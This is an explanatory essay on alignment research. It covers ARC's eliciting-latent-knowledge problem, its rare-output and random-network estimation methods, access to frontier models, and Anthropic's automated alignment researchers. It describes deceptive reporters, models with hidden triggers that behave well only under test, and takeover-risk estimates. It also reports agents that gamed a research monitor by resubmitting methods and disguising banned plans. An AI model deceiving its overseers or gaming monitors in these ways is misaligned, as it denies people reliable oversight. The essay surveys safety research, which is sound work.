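More cameras would help up to a point, but ARC didn't want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated system might carry out a plan that defeated them all. ARC also thought it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that was supposed to guard it.

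*Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of a contest it ran in early 2022, describes the difficulty more generally. The predictor and a person each model the same world, so there should be a way to translate between their models, but nobody knows how to find it. If designers search for any translation that fits the examples, they may get one that translates only the camera images and fills in the rest as a person would.

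According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, some entrants proposed using pairs of worlds that look identical on camera. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answer in both because the images are the same, while the honest reporter gives different answers. Designers could reward reporters whose answers depend on more than the images. But this isn't enough by itself, because a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with an irrelevant detail, such as the color of the thief's shoes.

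The human simulator may never appear in practice, because ordinary training could produce an honest reporter if one is easier for a network to learn. ARC set this possibility aside because it wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. OpenAI's weak-to-strong researchers, who cited ARC's problem, instead tested how much of a strong model's knowledge they could draw out with a weak teacher. As the division-of-labor view predicts, theorists outside the company posed the problem and researchers inside it ran the experiment.

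### Presuming independence

ARC then looked for ways to tell why a network gives a particular answer. Suppose the reporter normally answers that the diamond is safe because the diamond is there. If it gives the same answer in a new situation because someone tampered with the camera, the explanation for its normal answers won't fit this one. With this method, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, the designers could flag the answer as suspicious without knowing what had gone wrong.

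A full mathematical proof about a large network's behavior is probably out of reach, so ARC turned to a looser kind of argument. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a shortcut that mathematicians already use. If nobody has any information about how two quantities X and Y are related, the default estimate is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y],

where E is the average value. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the rule as presuming that two quantities are independent until someone presents an argument to the contrary. When someone does, the estimate changes.

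ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. A detector classes a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ of them, while estimating the chances of the three conditions separately takes only about 3 million. Suppose a researcher discovers that the same part of the network causes the first two conditions, so they always occur together. The chance of both is then 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹², and the estimated chance of a catastrophe rises by a factor of a million, to 10⁻¹².

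Someone could reach almost any estimate by choosing which relationships to mention. The main open problem for Christiano and colleagues is therefore whether any procedure can accept sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. They describe a simple procedure and show that it is inadequate.

ARC's hope also depends on there being an explanation to find. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives the example of simulated billiard balls that unexpectedly gather on one side of the table. He says that people have eventually explained nearly every surprise of this kind in mathematics and physics, and he thinks neural networks differ only in being much more complicated. For now, nobody can predict from GPT-5.6's workings how often it will solve a simple type of math problem, so researchers have to run it and count.

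### Rare outputs in small language models

The first test of ARC's approach on language models had unfavorable results. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a model would produce an output too rare to show up in ordinary testing. Even very rare failures can matter because companies run models on far more inputs after release than during training, and users may look for inputs that cause trouble. Hilton had moved to ARC from OpenAI.

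"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models", a paper from the Alignment Research Center, tested three small models on random text of eight kinds, including Spanish and computer code. For each kind, the researchers chose 256 tokens that the model would produce between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimate was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so simple sampling would usually miss the token. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model about 4.3 billion times.

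ARC's method, which relies on presuming independence, works like this:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record its internal activity just before it chooses a token.
2. Split each record into two parts, chosen so that they are uncorrelated across the inputs.
3. Presume that the parts are independent, and combine every example of one part with every example of the other. This gives n² artificial records.
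4. Count the share of artificial records that would produce the rare token.

With 65,536 real runs, step 3 gives about 4.3 billion artificial records. The method did better than simple sampling but worse than importance sampling, in which researchers search for inputs that make the token more likely and then correct the estimate to account for the search.

Wu and Hilton still think their approach is worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the behavior. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating how often that code will appear is easy, because the codes behave as if random. An AI system with a hidden trigger could pose a similar problem. In a talk that FAR.AI summarizes in *Low probability estimation*, Hilton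 imagined a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

The experiment was also much easier than the real problem. Wu and Hilton chose each input token independently, but the tokens in real text depend on one another. They also tried to predict only a single output token, which a company could block if it were worried about it.

### Beating sampling on random networks

In 2025 ARC began judging its methods against sampling, the standard method of running a network on random inputs and averaging the results. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that ARC previously had no particular benchmark for whether its methods were good enough. ARC conjectures that for any type of network, some "mechanistic" method can do at least as well as sampling with about the same amount of computation, if it has a short explanation of the network's structure.

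ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Say a network has about a million possible inputs and a rough calculation suggests its average output is 0. If it outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs, sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method revises the estimate only for those 100 inputs, which gives an average of about 0.0001, until someone provides a reason to expect the others to be similar. This much caution would be excessive for most software, but it makes sense if a model might behave well only when it detects a test.

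ARC argues that its mechanistic method, though cautious, could compete with sampling because any pattern sampling can detect must have a cause. Suppose a rough calculation gives a 50% chance that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. The cause might be that the circuit uses only 10 of the bits, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. Once the mechanistic method has identified those bits, it can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

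The strongest result so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. They estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights over random inputs, without running any inputs through it. Instead, their method carries a statistical summary from layer to layer. The summary starts with each unit's average and the correlations between pairs of units, and can include relationships among three or four units for more accuracy.

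For a network with n units per layer, they prove that their best version reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to

n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

The method's advantage over sampling grows with the width of the network. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and assumes that ε is small enough and that each unit applies a polynomial to its input, but the method also worked in experiments with the functions engineers use in practice. With 256 units per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when it tracked relationships among four units.

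It also did well on rare events, where ARC's 2024 method had performed poorly. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. With the same computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than one in 5,695. However, these comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations, and the current software spends most of its running time on steps that involve few of them.

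The more serious limitation is that a network with random weights hasn't learned anything. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their guarantees apply only while the weights are still random. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project helped pay for the work, and ARC has since started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve on its methods.

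### What ARC hasn't shown

An ARC researcher gives a candid account of the gaps in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), speaking for himself and not for the organization. The plan is to watch a model during training, record each new piece of structure as it appears, use the record to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to make that estimate smaller. Most of this doesn't exist yet:

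- ARC doesn't have a single nontrivial case of learned structure that it fully understands. The researcher says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".
- Its results assume that inputs come from a known formula, which isn't true of what people type into a chatbot. ARC has spent very little time on this problem.
- Someone has to define good behavior in a form that a computer can evaluate. He thinks this is the most neglected part of the plan.
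- Nobody has managed to state mechanistic anomaly detection as a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

ARC intended mechanistic anomaly detection to solve the problem it had illustrated with an AI guarding a vault, which is how to tell a model that reports what it knows from one that reports what a human would believe. More than four years after describing that problem, ARC can estimate a random network's average output but still can't make that distinction.

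The plan would also be hard to carry out without a company's help. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it does. If a network's weights could hide their structure in the same way, studying the finished network might be hopeless, so ARC wants to watch the training, which the developer would have to allow. *Competing with sampling* also suggests that finding the explanation could take as much computation as training the model, doubling the total. ARC considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe, but OpenAI's executives reportedly refused much smaller requests from the Superalignment team.

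David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written at length about the difficulties with ARC's plan, but in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* he also tries to explain why it could work. Training gets language models to learn a lot about the world, even though they have no room to memorize separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, and there is no obvious rule for when to replace such facts with a theory. He suggests that a similar search might find good explanations, even if nobody can say in advance how it would choose among them.

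In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano is fairly confident that neural networks have explanations, but thinks there is a less than even chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. In 2021 he gave even odds, but only that a convincing algorithm was possible, not that ARC would find it in time. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

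He was recruiting staff when he wrote this, so he had a reason to sound optimistic. But he also says that if ARC's bet is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. And he now believes most alignment research should aim at scientific understanding of models, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods like ARC's.

### METR and the government

Besides its theoretical work, ARC tested what AI models could do on their own. Beth Barnes, who had run the debate experiments with people at OpenAI, led the team that did this, ARC Evals. LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists her August 2023 announcement of the team's report on how language-model agents handled realistic tasks. Later that year, the team became a separate nonprofit called METR. The split put theory and experiments in separate organizations, as Christiano's departure from OpenAI had.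 METR's researchers needed companies to let them test their newest models, while ARC's theorists could do most of their work without that access.

In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. He stayed involved in ARC's research, advising on the 2024 study of rare outputs and helping to lead the 2026 work on random networks.

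He has now returned to ARC as executive director, with Hilton as vice president of research, and plans to spend most of the next six months on its research agenda. He still works for CAISI one day a week and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. These two roles probably give him more influence over AI companies than he had as a researcher at one, but they leave him less time for the theory he left OpenAI to do.

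### Where the others went

The table covers some of the best-known researchers who left the companies' programs. It leaves out people who stayed, such as Everitt and Krakovna, so it can't show how common leaving was.

| Researcher | Earlier work | Destination | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Debate at OpenAI | DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, then Resolution | Continued theory, alongside experiments and government work |
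| Dario Amodei | Amplification and debate at OpenAI | Anthropic | Co-founded another company and runs it |
| Beth Barnes | Debate experiments with people at OpenAI | ARC, then METR | Turned to testing AI models |
| Jacob Hilton | WebGPT and InstructGPT at OpenAI | ARC | Turned from experiments to theory |
| Richard Ngo | Impact measures at DeepMind | OpenAI by 2022 | Joined another company and did conceptual work on power-seeking |
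| Jan Leike | Superalignment at OpenAI | Anthropic | Joined another company and continued experiments |
| Scott Aaronson | Alignment theory and watermarking at OpenAI | University of Texas at Austin | Continued theory |

Barnes and Hilton both left OpenAI for ARC. Barnes, who had worked on a theoretical program, went on to measure what real models can do. Hilton had trained language models for OpenAI before he turned to proving theorems about random ones. Their careers don't fit neatly with the idea that theorists leave companies while experimenters stay.

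## Does theory outside companies suffer without frontier models?

Theorists outside AI companies have probably lost little so far. Most of their results needed no frontier model, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best commercial ones. Debate is the main exception, because testing it properly may require training very capable models. The outside theorists' disadvantage could grow now that companies have unreleased models that write mathematical proofs and Anthropic has begun using its models to do alignment research.

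### Kinds of access

Frontier access means use of the most capable models. It can include any of the following:

- Querying is sending a model text and reading its answers. It is enough to stage a debate between two models, but not to train them to debate better.
- Fine-tuning is training a finished model further on new examples. Companies have sold this for some closed models without letting customers see the weights.
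- Access to weights and activations lets researchers study a model's parameters and internal activity. ARC's proposed reporter, which would read what a predictor knows, depends on this.
- Access to training runs includes the data, the intermediate versions of the model and the chance to change the training method.
- Computing power is a separate need, because a large model is of little use to someone who can't afford to run it.
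- Unpublished knowledge includes failed experiments and the habits of thought that come from working with models. In 2021 Christiano noticed that experimentally minded researchers shared a set of intuitions about how alien a model's knowledge would be, which he didn't think anyone had written up properly.
- Influence over deployment decides whether a company ever uses a method.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can query it, fine-tune it and inspect its weights. Outsiders mainly lack access to the strongest models, knowledge of how companies train them and influence over how companies use them.

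### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the difference between them, so the lag for any single model is a rough estimate.

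The real gap may be about eight months rather than four. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, argues that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. Some of its evidence comes from private tests, which could exaggerate the gap if the outside firms hosting open-weight models run them badly. The gap also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly.

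Even eight months is short compared with the time this research takes. The obfuscated arguments problem has been open since 2020, and ARC took more than four years to get from its thought experiment about a diamond in a vault to estimates for random networks. A theorist who needs a model as good as one a company sold last winter can usually get it before the theory is ready to test.

Model size no longer rules out the experiments that disappointed Christiano's team in 2020, when decomposition seemed to need models about 100 times the size of Curie. If Curie had 6.7 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens in training, as GPT-3 did, training it took roughly

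6 × (6.7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations.

A hundred times that is 1.2 × 10²⁴. In Epoch AI's data, the figure is 4.0 × 10²⁴ for the May 2025 open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for the January 2026 model Kimi K2.5.

The same data show a larger gap in training computation than in test scores. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, about 11 times the figure for Kimi K2.5. Outside researchers might therefore have to wait much longer than four months to study an effect that depends on the scale of training rather than on test performance.

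### What outside theorists have needed

The table lists five results covered earlier, the access each one required, and the access needed to apply each to a company's best model.

| Result | Who produced it | Access it needed | Access needed to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal treatment of the presumption of independence, 2022 | ARC | None | Weights |
| Estimates of rare outputs, 2024 | ARC | Weights and activations of three small language models | Weights and activations |
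| Estimates of a random network's average output, 2026 | ARC | None, because the researchers generated the networks | Weights, and probably a record of training |
| Definition of impact incentives, 2024 | Ryan Carey, Oxford | None | A causal model of the system and its users, or data on how users would change without it |
| Repair of the prover-estimator debate theorem, 2026 | Three university researchers, with the original authors | None | Training runs with models that can argue at length |

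None of these results needed a frontier model, but they can't show that outsiders lose nothing, because people without access choose problems they can solve without it. The table can't include theories that outsiders would have developed if they had seen something strange in a company's training run.

Applying theoretical results is harder without access to frontier models. A theorist can't observe how structure forms during training if the developer publishes only the final weights, and a company may not publish even those. Researchers can use small models instead only if their findings also hold for large ones, and checking that requires a large model.

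Adoption usually needs insiders too, as Christiano argued in 2021, but having an insider isn't always enough. Aaronson failed to get OpenAI to watermark text while he worked there, and European legislators later got the company to do it.

### 722 manuscripts from a model nobody else can use

A company's most capable model may now be able to do some of a theorist's work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on ten research-level problems in February 2026. In May, the company published another unreleased model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Anthropic and Google have also reported mathematical advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

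The largest release came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The release includes summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups.

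Some of the claims concern complexity theory, the branch of mathematics behind debate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. A model that can prove such things might also help prove theorems about debaters with limited computing power, but the news coverage mentions no alignment theorem among the manuscripts.

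OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. The company revised another 14, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mathematicians have to check the rest for errors themselves.

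OpenAI had consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel wanted companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind each result. OpenAI gave an average for the computing power, but didn't name the model or publish its prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the panel confirmed the results. That seems wrong, since International Business Times reports that the panel hasn't endorsed them, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes OpenAI's mathematical advisers calling the release "the beginning, not the completion".

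Outsiders can check the proofs in the manuscripts, but not how OpenAI got them. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That list would help theorists decide whether to wait for such a model, because it would show which kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

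Several mathematicians suspect that the model also came up with some of the problems, because those problems are so specialized or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the company has an advantage in choosing questions as well as in answering them.

A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge studied OpenAI's September solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports their finding that the computer-checked Lean code doesn't correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one. In alignment, a similar mismatch could arise between a theorem and what people want from it. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of safe behavior,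 but people still have to decide whether the definition captures what they care about. Aaronson found this harder than the proofs, and OpenAI's model has not been shown to help with it.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether models could do alignment research themselves. (Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who built the watermark prototype at OpenAI, now works at Anthropic.) They studied ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. The main experiment works like this:

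1. Four agents survey the research on one kind of failure.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. Each agent trains a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores it.
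5. The agents read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five tests, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero, instead of the 33% an ordinary average would give, so an agent can't score well by improving only on the easy tests.

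For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents hadn't been told about. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This somewhat supports testing ideas on small models, though only over a modest range of sizes.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The comparison favored the agents, which could learn from about 150 scored attempts while each person's idea got a single try, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

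The monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. Some tried to disguise a banned plan, and one reasoned that it could defend its copied test format "as a generic pressure pattern".

Outsiders could repeat most of this. Chen and colleagues published their code, and the small models are free to download. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the graphics processors. That is less than the $1,200 one human researcher could earn for eight hours' work. Apparently, no independent team has repeated the work yet.

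Nobody outside Anthropic can check the result of one experiment or try a different method on the same model, because only Anthropic has that model. It is an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent about 60 hours producing training data for it. With about 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65% on an automated audit for the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The comparison favors Sonnet, which had been choosing data to do well on that same audit, while Anthropic's own training had to cover much more.

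So far this gives companies an advantage in fixing failures that someone can already measure. Chen and colleagues contrast their tasks with scalable oversight and with getting a model to reveal what it knows, which lack such tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, argue that on such tasks automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company might then trust an unsafe model. If they are right, a company with a powerful research model would need more criticism from outside theorists, and would need to show them enough of its research to make that criticism possible.

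### Who gets access, and on what terms

Most access programs let researchers query models. ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which OpenAI announced in 2026, gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of the company's best ChatGPT models. It doesn't give them access to weights, training runs or the unreleased model behind the manuscripts.

A fellowship can give outside researchers deeper access to a company's models. Anthropic's study of automated researchers lists Chen Yueh-Han, who took part through the company's fellows program, as first author and Jiaxin Wen of UC Berkeley as a coauthor. They could report on an internal version of Claude because they were working with the company, so the study is not an independent test of the company's claims.

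OpenAI has also chosen outside experts to examine particular results. In late October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. Two of the hypothesis's originators are among the reviewers. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the reviewers say that taking part doesn't certify the result, and one of them, Ryan Williams, says they are unpaid and signed no confidentiality agreement. A separate committee of five physicists has a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of particle physics, which OpenAI is keeping private while the committee decides what to do with it.

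A day before the announcement, the advisory panel had recommended against this kind of arrangement. It warned that letting companies choose who sees results first leads to unequal access and biased selection, and lets companies borrow the reputations of the people they choose. Alignment theorists would face the same problems if a company showed its private results only to people it expected to be sympathetic.

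In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release, so that it could test them and study their safety. These agreements don't give outside theorists any right to use the models, and that includes ARC, even though Christiano advises CAISI.

### How to tell whether access is the constraint

A funder could test whether theory groups outside companies need frontier models by asking them to write down a question and what would count as an answer. Half of the groups would get a company's weights and training records, and the others would get the same value in salaries and computing power for open-weight models. If only the groups with company access made progress, access would be the constraint. Equal progress would suggest that money or staff mattered more. If neither half made progress,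 the groups would probably need better ideas. Nobody appears to have tried this test.

The release of stronger open-weight models provides a rougher test. By May 2025, outsiders could download models past Christiano's threshold. If they had been waiting only for capability, they should then have returned to amplification, but there is no well-known attempt at the full 2018 method. A lack of access doesn't explain that. It also doesn't explain why ARC has yet to fully understand a nontrivial piece of learned structure, since ARC could train its own small network to study.

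If a company releases a private research model and outside theorists then quickly prove conjectures they had stated precisely years before, not having the model had held them back. This test would not cover mechanistic anomaly detection, which still has no precise statement.

Theoretical work on debate is the most likely to be suffering from a lack of access to frontier models. If Resolution published the design of an experiment that needed a larger training run than it could afford, and a company then trained the debaters and got a result that required changes to the theorems, that would be good evidence that Resolution had the ideas and the staff but lacked the model.
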